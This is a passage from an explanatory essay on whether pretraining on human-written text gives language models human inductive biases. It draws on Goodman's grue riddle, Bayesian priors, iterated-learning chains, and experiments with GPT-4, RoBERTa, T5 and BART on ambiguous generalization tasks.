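# Whether pretraining on human-generated data transfers human inductive biases to models

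## Inductive bias, Goodman's riddle and how language models are trained

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the examples equally well. Every learner that goes beyond its examples has such biases, including a child learning to form questions and a neural network sorting photographs. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote, and they pick up a great deal of what people have said about the world. It is much less clear whether they also pick up people's inductive biases. This matters to developers, who train models on limited sets of examples and usually expect them to extend those examples the way a person would.

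### Rules that fit the same data

Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each number doubles the one before. But the same five numbers are also the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by drawing straight lines between every pair of n points on its edge, for n from 1 to 5. With six points, the count is 31. Other rules can produce any sixth number. The formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) gives the same first five numbers for any value of c, because the second term is zero for n from 1 to 5, and c can be chosen to give any value for the sixth.

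Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" for cases where the available evidence may be too weak to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or several other combinations. A receipt would settle the question, but a learner often has to act before it gets such decisive evidence.

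Something other than the data must then make the choice. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than consistency with the examples. Gordon and DesJardins quote this definition in an overview of bias in machine learning and widen it to any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner forms or selects, but the narrower sense is the useful one here. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, point out that a bias may exclude some rules altogether or merely favour some over others. Their example is the recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. It can in principle represent any rule, but it tends to settle on rules about words that are close together.

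### Grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even the plainest generalizations face the difficulty raised by number puzzles, which can look like a trick because the rival rule is so much more elaborate than the obvious one. For some future time t, an object is *grue* if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green stone examined before t is grue, and so is a blue stone that nobody examines until after t.

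Suppose that a gemologist has examined a thousand emeralds before t and found every one green. Each was examined before t and is green, so each is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both have a thousand favourable instances and no exceptions. But the first hypothesis implies that the first emerald examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. We can construct as many rival hypotheses as we like by choosing other times and colours, so good inductive reasoning must involve more than counting favourable instances.

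The natural reply is that "grue" cheats by mentioning a time. Rudolf Carnap, the logician, proposed in 1947 that induction should use only predicates whose definitions refer to no particular time or place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out why this fails. Define *bleen* as the mirror image of grue: examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. Now imagine speakers who learn "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. To explain English to them, one would have to offer these definitions:

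- *green*: examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen
- *blue*: examined before t and bleen, or not so examined and grue

For these speakers, the definition of "green" includes a date, so whether a predicate counts as time-dependent varies with the language one starts from. The two vocabularies define each other in the same way, so no test of a word's grammatical or logical form can tell which predicates are suitable for induction.

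The philosopher Richard Swinburne tried to rescue Carnap's idea by asking whether one can tell that a word applies to a thing without knowing where or when the thing is. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that this test excludes some good predicates and admits some bad ones. It excludes "born in France", although a random sample of a group is a good guide to how many of its members were born there. It admits some gerrymandered predicates, which fit past cases but group things in a way people find unnatural. One can build such a predicate by describing each object in the sample so minutely that nothing else fits the description, joining the descriptions with "or", and adding "or is blue" at the end. The resulting predicate mentions no date and is true of everything in the sample, but outside the sample it is true only of blue things. A neural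 network that memorized its training examples and answered arbitrarily everywhere else would be following a rule of the same form.

Goodman's own solution relies on how much people have used a predicate in past predictions, which he called its *entrenchment*. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue". When two hypotheses have done equally well so far but make conflicting predictions, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. If neither predicate is better entrenched, the theory supports neither hypothesis. Words that pick out the same things as "green" share its record, so the French word "vert" is just as well entrenched.

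A drawback of this solution is that it makes sound induction depend on what a community has habitually said. A community that had always predicted with "grue" would, by the same rule, be right to expect blue emeralds after t. Some philosophers find that hard to accept. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment is inadequate as a solution, and the philosopher Elliott Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, sees no reason to think a word's familiarity bears on what anyone ought to believe, unless one has already decided that it does. Entrenchment is still plausible as a description of how people actually choose between predicates, and since much of a community's record of predictions is in writing, it gives one reason to think that text might carry human biases.

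Thorn and Schurz defend projecting "green" without appealing to language. They assume that the sample is random and that picking an object for it does not change the object. Suppose that 90% of emeralds are green and the rest are blue. A large random sample will be about 90% green, and so will the remaining emeralds, so projecting greenness works. The sample will also be about 90% grue, since every green emerald in it is grue. But among the remaining emeralds only the blue ones are grue, which is about 10%. Projecting grueness therefore fails badly, and would succeed only if the two colours were about equally common. This asymmetry between the predicates is real, but it depends on the new cases coming from the same population as the old ones. A model often meets cases quite unlike its training examples, and the argument does not guarantee that projecting "green" will work for those.

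### Bayes' rule and the prior

Probability theory makes the role of bias exact. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. Write the rule out for two hypotheses, divide one line by the other, and P(E) cancels:

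P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Sober applies this to the emeralds. The ones examined so far were bound to be green whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and only the ratio of the priors remains. Suppose the green hypothesis starts at 0.2, the grue hypothesis at 0.002, and the evidence had a prior probability of 0.25. The evidence raises the two hypotheses to 0.8 and 0.008, so green is still a hundred times as probable as grue. Because both hypotheses gain probability, Sober rejects Goodman's claim that observed emeralds do not confirm "all emeralds are grue" at all.

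Predictions about the next case also depend on the prior, as an example with two emeralds shows. There are four possible sequences of colours, and one has to give each a probability before looking. The table shows three ways of doing so and what each implies about the second emerald if the first is green.

| Prior | Green, green | Green, blue | Blue, green | Blue, blue | Chance that the second is green |
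|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences equal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Same colour favoured | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Different colours favoured | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A learner who starts with the first row learns nothing about the second emerald from the first, though that row may look like the unprejudiced choice. Sober illustrates this with coloured balls. Drawing a green ball first doubles the probability that both are green, from 1/4 to 1/2, but doesn't change the probability that the second is green. The second row is ordinary induction. If t falls between the two examinations, the third row describes a learner who expects emeralds to be alike in whether they are grue or bleen. All three learners have seen the same emerald, and none has made an arithmetic error.

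It is harder to say what could justify one prior over another. Sober thinks that a personal prior only reflects what somebody happens to find plausible, and does not see how anyone could establish an objective one without experience. According to Sober, people favour "green" because they hold a rough theory of the world in which emeralds share a microstructure and microstructure determines colour. That theory is itself a commitment about the future that past observations alone cannot supply. Research on language models can mostly set aside the question of justification. A prior compactly describes a network's tendency to generalize one way rather than another, even though the network does not keep a list of hypotheses with a probability for each.

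### How language models are trained

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage. A program splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, without supplying the rules that produced the text.

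A pretrained model continues documents, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good replies. The model then writes its own replies, and human raters, other models or automatic checks score them. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. The part of post-training that uses sample replies is fine-tuning, but researchers and companies also fine-tune models for narrower purposes, such as sorting legal documents. A few thousand examples fit many different rules, so the model's biases can strongly affect which rule it learns.

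*In-context learning* is when a model infers a pattern from examples in its prompt, the text it is given, without any training or change to its weights. For example, a user can write five English words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, and then add a sixth word alone. A capable model will usually reverse the sixth. It does not carry the pattern over to a new conversation that lacks those examples.

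### Where a bias can sit

A language model's preference for one rule over another may come from its architecture and optimizer, its pretrained weights, or the prompt.

The architecture is the way the network's parts are connected, and the optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Both are chosen before training begins. The recurrent network's bias towards nearby words comes from its architecture. The optimizer matters because many settings of the weights can fit the same examples perfectly but give different answers on other inputs. It moves from a starting point in small steps, and the size of the steps and the order of the examples can affect which of these settings it reaches.

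Pretraining changes that starting point. Warstadt and colleagues describe a pretrained network as a learner that enters fine-tuning with existing preferences and searches the possible rules differently from a network with random weights. They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In one task, the model had to sort sentences into two classes. In every training sentence of the first class, the main verb ended in "-ing" and the word "the" came before "a", so a rule about grammar and a rule about word order fitted equally well. They then tested the model on sentences where the two rules gave opposite answers. Across twenty tasks of this kind, versions of RoBERTa pretrained on more text favoured the grammatical rule more strongly.

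In the same experiments, versions trained on relatively little text could already detect the grammatical features when a task required it, but they still relied on superficial features when either kind would solve the task. A network can thus represent a human distinction without generalizing by it, so finding a concept inside a model is weak evidence about the model's biases. Post-training alters the same weights, so a preference found in a finished assistant might come from pretraining or post-training. The direct way to find out is to test the model as it was before post-training.

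A prompt can change how a model continues a sequence without changing the model's weights. If 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 follows a sentence about dividing bacteria, 32 is the natural continuation, but if it follows a sentence about points on a circle, 31 also becomes plausible. In Bayesian terms, the opening sentence changes the prior over rules before the first number. An experimenter who tries only one wording may therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for a lasting bias of the model.

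## What it would mean for human biases to transfer, and why text might carry them

A model can resemble people in ways that reveal little about how it learns. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a puzzle that helps to distinguish these resemblances from ones that reveal more. A learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess which other strings are valid. A learner who thinks of counting might guess "3,4 -> 5", while one who looks for strings that share characters with the example might guess "3,4 -> 3", and both guesses are consistent with the example.

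Suppose most people think of counting when they see strings like "3,4 -> 5". A language model could reproduce that fact by repeating a textbook's remark that people read such strings as steps along the number line. It could predict people's answers by giving "3,4 -> 5" when someone asks what a typical person would guess. Or it could extend the strings by counting when it learns from them, whether or not anyone has mentioned people. Only the last is transfer of an inductive bias. A historian of medicine can predict how a medieval physician would have treated a fever without being inclined to treat it that way, and a model might likewise reproduce or predict a human preference without that preference guiding how it learns.

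Prompting makes it harder to distinguish a model's predictions of how people generalize from human biases in the model's own generalizations. When a model continues a list of examples that a person seems to have written, a good prediction of the person's next line is also a generalization from the examples. Fine-tuning separates the two better, because its examples need not look like anything a person would write.

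### Testing for transfer

Warstadt and colleagues directly measured whether RoBERTa prefers the kinds of rules that people favour. They trained it on examples that fit both a rule people favour and one they don't, then tested it on new cases where the two rules give different answers. The share of answers that follow the rule people favour measures the bias.

A high share could come from a model's architecture rather than from the human text it was trained on. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, cite an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni in which networks of several designs, none trained on human text, learned from the same ambiguous examples. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, seemed to infer the human rule, which concerns nested structure. So did recurrent networks with attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any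 earlier word. Recurrent networks without attention and convolutional networks, which scan for local patterns, chose rules about linear order.

The test needs a control, which is the same network trained on the same ambiguous examples but starting from random weights. If the pretrained network follows the human rule in 90% of test cases and the control does so in 85%, pretraining accounts for only five percentage points, compared with fifty if the control does so in 40%. Both networks must first master the training examples, since a network that hasn't learned the task has no rule to compare. Pretraining another copy on data that no person wrote, such as sequences from a simple program, helps check whether any structured data would have the same effect. The experimenter can also invent the test material, such as a taxonomy that no text describes, so that the model can't recall an answer from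 pretraining.

Even the control, an unpretrained copy of the network, has a design that already suits human language. Chemla and Nefdt point out that companies and academics have tried a vast number of designs and kept the ones that handled human language best. Comparing the network with its unpretrained copy still isolates what pretraining adds. But if the copy is fairly human-like, that is weak evidence about how learners in general behave, because developers selected its design partly for how well it handled human language.

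### The argument from text

The case for transfer runs as follows.

1. Learners who share human biases produce the text.
2. Predicting that text well rewards a network for representing the features that its writers keep track of.
3. A network can use a feature it already represents more cheaply than one it has to build.
4. So when later examples fit several rules, the network will tend to choose the rule that people would choose.

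Text mostly records conclusions, which is a difficulty for the opening step. A field guide lists a mushroom as poisonous without recording how anyone worked that out or which rival explanations they passed over. A model trained on the guide learns that the mushroom is poisonous, but the guide doesn't include the preferences that led people to that conclusion.

Text might carry human biases because most of what people write has passed through many earlier learners, each of whom could reshape it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the effect of this over time by studying *iterated learning*, in which a learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and then produces the data the next learner learns from. Children learn a language in roughly this way, from people who once learned it themselves.

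### Why a chain of learners converges to its prior

Assume that all the learners share a prior P(h) and that each sees only the data d from the learner before. Each applies Bayes' rule and then samples from the result, so that it adopts a hypothesis with a chance equal to that hypothesis's posterior probability. Now suppose that at some point in the chain the chance that a learner holds h is exactly P(h). The data that this learner produces have probability

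P(d) = Σₕ P(d | h) P(h)

The next learner sees d with this probability and adopts a hypothesis h′ with probability P(h′ | d). Summing over all the data it might see gives

Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = Σ_d [P(d | h′) P(h′) / P(d)] × P(d) = P(h′) Σ_d P(d | h′) = P(h′)

The two P(d) terms cancel, and the last sum is 1 because it runs over everything that a speaker with hypothesis h′ might produce. So if one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. A standard theorem about Markov chains, which are processes where each step depends only on the one before, shows that the chain approaches this distribution from any starting point. The main condition is that learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. Intuitively, the starting point stops mattering because the initial data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

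Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, here called A and B, that apply the same word to different sets of objects. In one of the settings they plot, the languages agree on half of the objects that people come across, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and learners give A a prior probability of 0.6. Each learner hears one speaker describe one object.

If the languages agree about the object, the learner's probability for A stays at 0.6. A description that suits A raises it to (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 0.966. A description that suits B lowers it to (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.073. Someone who speaks A produces these three kinds of description with probabilities 0.5, 0.475 and 0.025, so the next learner adopts A with probability

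0.5 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.966 + 0.025 × 0.073 = 0.761

If the speaker uses B, the weights 0.475 and 0.025 change places and the answer is 0.359. Repeating the calculation along the chain gives these chances that a learner speaks A:

| Position in the chain | First learner speaks A | First learner speaks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
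| 6 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

After six learners, almost nothing remains of the original language, and the prior of 0.6 has replaced it. With more informative data, the chain changes more slowly but still ends at the prior.

Human learners behave in a broadly similar way. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, ran chains in which people learned how one quantity depended on another and passed their guesses to the next person. According to a summary in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the guesses settled on straight rising lines within one to four generations, whatever relation the chain started with.

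The theorem also suggests how a model could acquire a prior from conclusions alone. Imagine a collection of documents, each the product of its own long chain of learners. The hypotheses behind the documents would occur in proportion to the human prior. Having read the opening of a document, d₁, the best possible predictor would give a continuation d₂ the probability

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σₕ P(d₂ | h) P(h | d₁)

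A Bayesian learner with the human prior would make exactly this calculation. So a perfect predictor of these documents would generalize from examples in its prompt as people do, even if no document described anyone learning anything. But real text has few independent chains for grammar, because it contains at most a few thousand languages and much of it is in a handful of them. It may have many more chains for smaller matters, such as what tends to cause what.

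### What the chain leaves out

The result depends on learners sampling their hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish show that if each learner instead adopts the most probable hypothesis, the two-language chain ends with about 95% of learners speaking A for any prior on A between 0.5 and 0.95. Text from such a community would show which language people favoured, but not how strongly. A model trained on it could easily acquire a much stronger bias than its writers had.

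Text also reflects the world that people write about. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop the original proof's assumption that a language implies nothing about which events are common. Without it, chains of learners converge to a mixture of the learners' prior and the structure of their surroundings. In their experiment, the first person in each chain learned random names for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. Over time, the names came to distinguish squares by size when the sizes fell into two clusters, and by shade when the shades did. Each condition had only two chains of twenty people, but the pattern was clear. A model and a person may therefore generalize alike because both have learned about the same world, without one having inherited a bias from the other.

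In these proofs, Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including knowledge from other subjects and limits on memory. The prior is therefore not an inborn human nature. A text-trained model might absorb the part that comes from knowledge without the part that comes from a small working memory.

### Reading priors out of language models

Iterated learning can also be used to measure a language model's prior. If a chain eventually reflects only its learners' prior, a researcher can put the model in every position and see where the chain ends. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80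 and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of twelve rounds for each task.

They chose tasks for which psychologists had already measured human priors with the same method:

| Task | What GPT-4 saw and guessed | Where the chains ended |
|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | How often a gene was active with and without a protein; how often it would be in new samples | Close to the human pattern, both for proteins that activate genes and for proteins that block them |
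| Coin flips | The results of ten flips; the number of heads in 100 more | Mostly near 0% or 100% heads, like the human prior |
| Everyday quantities | A value so far, such as a man's age or a film's takings; the final total | Same most likely values as people, but sometimes a different overall spread |

The everyday quantities were lifespans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on the pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate these because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's guesses were more realistic. The model seems to have learned better information from text than most people have, without picking up their mistake.

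Zhu and Griffiths compared the model with people by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. They also tested how well the recovered causal priors predicted GPT-4's judgments about new samples. For activating proteins, predictions from the recovered prior correlated with those judgments at 0.86, against 0.85 for a flat prior that treats all strengths alike. For blocking proteins, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, though the flat prior had slightly lower error. A prior that psychologists had proposed for people, which favours a few strong causes, did worse than the flat prior in both cases. The recovered prior contains some information about how GPT-4 reasons, but these margins are small.

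A more serious problem with the coin result is that a model with no prior about coins could produce it, as Cui and Yu (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* Suppose the model just repeats the proportion it is shown. If it is shown seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 in 100, and the experimenter then draws ten new flips from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. By chance, these might include eight heads or six, so the proportion changes from round to round. The chain eventually reaches ten heads or none and stays there, because a prediction of no heads produces no heads in the next round, and likewise for all heads. A chain that starts with seven heads ends at ten with probability 0.7. Across many chains, the results pile up at both ends, as if the model had a strong prior that every coin is heavily biased.

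Varying the starting point can distinguish this from a real prior, because a chain that converges to a prior should end up in the same place wherever it starts. Cui and Yu tried this on six models, though not on the original GPT-4. In the coin task, GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the start almost exactly as the formula for simple copying predicts. Two Claude models' results did not depend on the start, but they settled around 50% heads, far from the extremes. In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions from any start. GPT-4's apparent prior about lifespans is therefore probably real, while its apparent prior about coins may be an artefact of the method.

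People also write about lifespans and film lengths often. A model that learned them as facts would give the same answers as one that had inherited a human way of learning. Causal strength is a better test, since the proteins in the question had no names and no text could have described their effects. But a network without pretraining cannot read the question, so it cannot serve as a control, and Zhu and Griffiths leave open how pretraining produces these priors.

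### Whether a predictor has to resemble its source

Even if text carries traces of human biases, a network might learn to predict it without taking on the preferences of the people who wrote it. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, distinguishes the probability distribution over the words people write from the joint distribution over those words and the hidden processes that produce them. Training pushes a model to match the first distribution but doesn't test whether it matches the second. A model can therefore predict the words well without matching the processes, but models now do so well on the words that Resnik would find it shocking if they had captured nothing important about the processes.

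Models trained on text may learn associations that people would choose not to reason by. Resnik gives the example that nurses work in healthcare and that, in American text, the word "nurse" often occurs near "she". People treat the first as part of what a nurse is, but many would refuse to use the second to guess a stranger's job. Next-word training rewards a model for learning both, without marking the second as off limits.

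The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* makes a stronger version of this objection. A programmer can predict what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine code as the computer does. Another thought experiment in the post is about whether a transformer that aliens trained on their own internet would have more in common with the aliens or with a transformer trained on ours. The post responds to the similar mistakes of people and models by arguing that two quite different systems can fall short at the same task to about the same degree. There are many ways to be wrong, so similar error rates are poor evidence of similar thinking.

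Commenters disagreed. One pointed to more than a dozen studies that compare language models with recordings of the human brain, and the post's author replied that the studies cover only the brain's language areas, not the rest of thought. Another defended the narrower claim that models do something like what people do in snap judgments, and proposed training a person and a fresh transformer on the same partly predictable sequence and comparing their mistakes. That would be a good experiment, but a fresh transformer has read no human text, so the comparison would be between the designs of brains and transformers and wouldn't test whether human text makes a transformer more human.

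Two learners share an inductive bias if they prefer the same generalizations, even when their internal workings differ. For human biases to transfer, a model must favor the same generalizations as people in cases that the text did not settle, and predicting the text well does not guarantee that it will.

*Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that the agreement will extend that far, because training data matter more than the design of the learner. It claims that few kinds of mind work well, so capable systems end up with similar concepts. As evidence, it cites accurate image classifiers, which tend to develop the same internal detectors for curves. It also predicts that a recurrent network as good as GPT-3 at predicting text would behave much like GPT-3. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment is a reason not to rely on this view, since networks that had learned the same examples inferred different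 rules. But their example sets were tiny compared with a training corpus, and fewer rules fit a vast amount of varied text. The essay lists the strangeness of large base models (models before post-training) among the reasons to doubt its view.

### From representing a feature to preferring it

Pretraining could plausibly lead a model to prefer rules based on features it already represents, because those rules are easier to learn. Suppose a network already contains a signal that is high when a sentence is in the past tense. To sort sentences by tense, fine-tuning only has to connect that signal to the output, which may take small changes to a few weights. A competing rule that depends on a feature the network lacks needs many weights to change together, and the early changes bring little improvement. Training therefore tends to reach the rule about tense first. Once the network gets every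 example right, little error remains to push it towards the other rule.

Griffiths and colleagues describe this idea mathematically in terms of meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. One form of meta-learning produces starting weights that act like a Bayesian prior. In another, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts to examples in its input, as a language model does when it learns in context. They conclude that a pretrained network can have quite different inductive biases from the same kind of network trained from scratch. Ordinary pretraining is close to the second form, since a long document often contains a pattern that is clear from its opening. It is less like the first, because next-word prediction does not train the weights to be easy to fine-tune. A model that generalizes as people do from examples in a prompt may therefore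 not do so when it is fine-tuned.

The amount of data that models need is another reason to doubt that they acquire human biases. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from about 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions of tokens and perform much worse when limited to a human-sized amount. They take this as evidence that the models lack human-like biases. A learner with enough examples can reach the right rule by ruling out the alternatives, even if it didn't favour that rule to begin with.

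This objection is strong against the claim that transformers start out like children, but weaker against transfer, which concerns the network's preferences after pretraining. A learner might need a trillion words to acquire a human-like bias and then learn a new task from ten examples. The relevant measures are how much data the pretrained network needs to learn something new and whether it makes mistakes in the same places as people. Griffiths and colleagues think pretraining can supply biases that once seemed to need built-in rules, but they also say that clear gaps remain between the biases of models and those of people.

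Even if a model can easily use human features, other features compete with them. Tracking which site a page came from, how its words are split into tokens and what year it was probably written can help a network predict web text, but a person learning from the same page would ignore most of this. Chemla and Nefdt describe a more striking case, in which automated searches for prompts that make a model name a country's capital found strings of apparent nonsense that work better than a plain English question. They argue that a model that learns English also learns a further language that no human would. The searches were designed to find such strings, so the strings may matter little in ordinary use. But they do show that a model's representations include features that people lack, and fine-tuning could lead the model to rely on one of those.

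A defender of the argument can reply that features which help with many kinds of text will be stronger and easier for the model to use than odd ones. That seems likely on average. But the argument requires the human feature to be the easiest one to use for a given task, and researchers have to check this for each task. The dispute over what motives an AI acquires in training depends partly on the same question.

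### A community that says "grue"

Goodman's emeralds are a useful test of the argument. Suppose the speakers whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" expect the first emerald examined after t to be blue, and a developer trains a language model on everything they wrote before t. Would the model also project "grue" and expect that emerald to be blue?

Much of their text would differ from English only in using "grue" for "green" and "bleen" for "blue". Every object examined before t is grue if it is green and bleen if it is blue, so the community's descriptions of those objects follow this pattern. Their forecasts do too, since they write that emeralds will always be grue where English speakers write that emeralds will always be green. A word starts out as an arbitrary label to a network, so replacing two labels throughout the text gives it nothing different to learn. A model trained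 only on such sentences could not acquire one colour bias rather than the other.

The difference would appear only where the text ties colour words to something else, such as wavelengths, paints or dates. An English physics book says that green things reflect light of about 530 nanometres, without mentioning a date. The other community's book would say that this holds for grue things examined before t, and that other grue things reflect light closer to 470. From enough sentences like this, the model could learn how colour words depend on the date, and might apply the pattern to objects the text never mentioned.

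One could check this with an ambiguous-training test on three networks, one pretrained on English, one pretrained on the community's text, and one not pretrained. All three would learn an invented word, "dax", from objects described by the wavelength they reflect and the date on which someone first examined them. Every example would come from before t, and every dax would reflect light near 530 nanometres. The networks would then classify objects first examined after t. If biases transfer, the network trained on English should pick out the objects near 530 nanometres as daxes, and the network trained on the community's text should pick out those near 470.

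An unpretrained network would probably not be neutral either. A rule that uses only the wavelength is simpler for it than one that also uses the date. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes, in setting out Goodman's riddle, that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. If the experimenter gave the networks a single number that already stood for "grue" or "bleen", the simpler rule would be the one that people find bizarre. A network that takes camera input might therefore project "green" because of how cameras encode light, regardless of any text it was trained on.

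People prefer the category green to grue. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that green things look alike to us because recognizing them helped our ancestors survive, while recognizing grue things would not have. As people learn words from one another, colour words stay in line with such preferences. In a laboratory experiment described in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013), people passed colour terms along a chain and arrived at categories like those of real languages.

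Human learners would therefore have trouble passing on the meaning of "grue". Suppose a child's priors about what a new colour word means match those in the earlier emerald example, 0.2 for green and 0.002 for grue. Every use of the word before t fits both meanings equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of green. A child who samples from the posterior will take "grue" to mean green about 99% of the time, whatever the parents meant, and the custom would nearly vanish in one generation. To preserve it, the parents would have to explain the date in words, and a model could learn the custom from those explanations.

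## Grammar: when pretraining makes models prefer hierarchical rules

To turn an English statement into a yes-no question, speakers move an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can" or "has", to the front. "The boy can read" becomes "Can the boy read?" Two rules fit this example. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and the linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They disagree when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in an example from Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*:

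- Statement: The boy who has talked can read.
- Hierarchical rule: Can the boy who has talked read?
- Linear rule: Has the boy who talked can read?

Nearly every ordinary English yes-no question fits both rules, yet children between three and five follow the hierarchical rule far more often than the other. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky take this as evidence that people are born with a preference for rules about nested structure, because the speech children hear seems to contain too little information for them to learn it. The example also suits research on transfer because the human preference is well documented and the rival rule is easy to state.

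### How much text the preference takes

Without pretraining, transformers have often favoured linear rules. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports a strong preference for them and attributes the architecture's success on grammar tests to massive training sets. But unpretrained transformers inferred nested rules in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, so the architecture's own bias seems to depend on the task and training method.

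Warstadt and colleagues measured how much text it took to change a model's preference. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words. Each test with ambiguous training data paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, such as the length of the sentence or whether it contained "the". Scores ran from −1 for a model that always followed the surface rule to 1 for one that always followed the linguistic rule.

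Models pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rules. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the linguistic rules with any regularity, and it still followed surface rules much of the time. The preference changed somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages that the smaller collections lacked, so the quantity of text may not fully explain the change.

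In another condition, called inoculation, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training examples with examples that fitted only the linguistic rule. This can reveal differences between models that all favour surface rules, because models with a weaker surface bias need fewer of these examples to switch to the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of clarifying examples at which linguistic rules began to win |
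|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | The change was already under way with none |

The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without inoculation, but they readily relied on whether a sentence was capitalized like a title. RoBERTa-base usually did not rely on the presence of the word "the", even when it predicted the right answer perfectly. Only some of the linguistic features involve nested structure (finding the main verb does, but spotting an irregular past tense does not), so these scores measure a preference for grammar more broadly.

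### Pretrained and unpretrained networks on the same task

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, tested the hierarchical rule more directly with sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one sentence and write out another. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, which were pretrained on English, and the multilingual versions mT5 and mBART. The models had to turn statements into questions and active sentences into passive ones. In the passive task, the linear rule moves the second noun phrase to the front. Given "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", the hierarchical rule produces "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns", and the linear rule produces "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses".

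In about half of the 100,000 training examples, the model only had to copy a sentence. Sentences with complicated subjects appeared only in these copying examples. The table shows how often each network moved the right auxiliary or noun when the rules gave different answers. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
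|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

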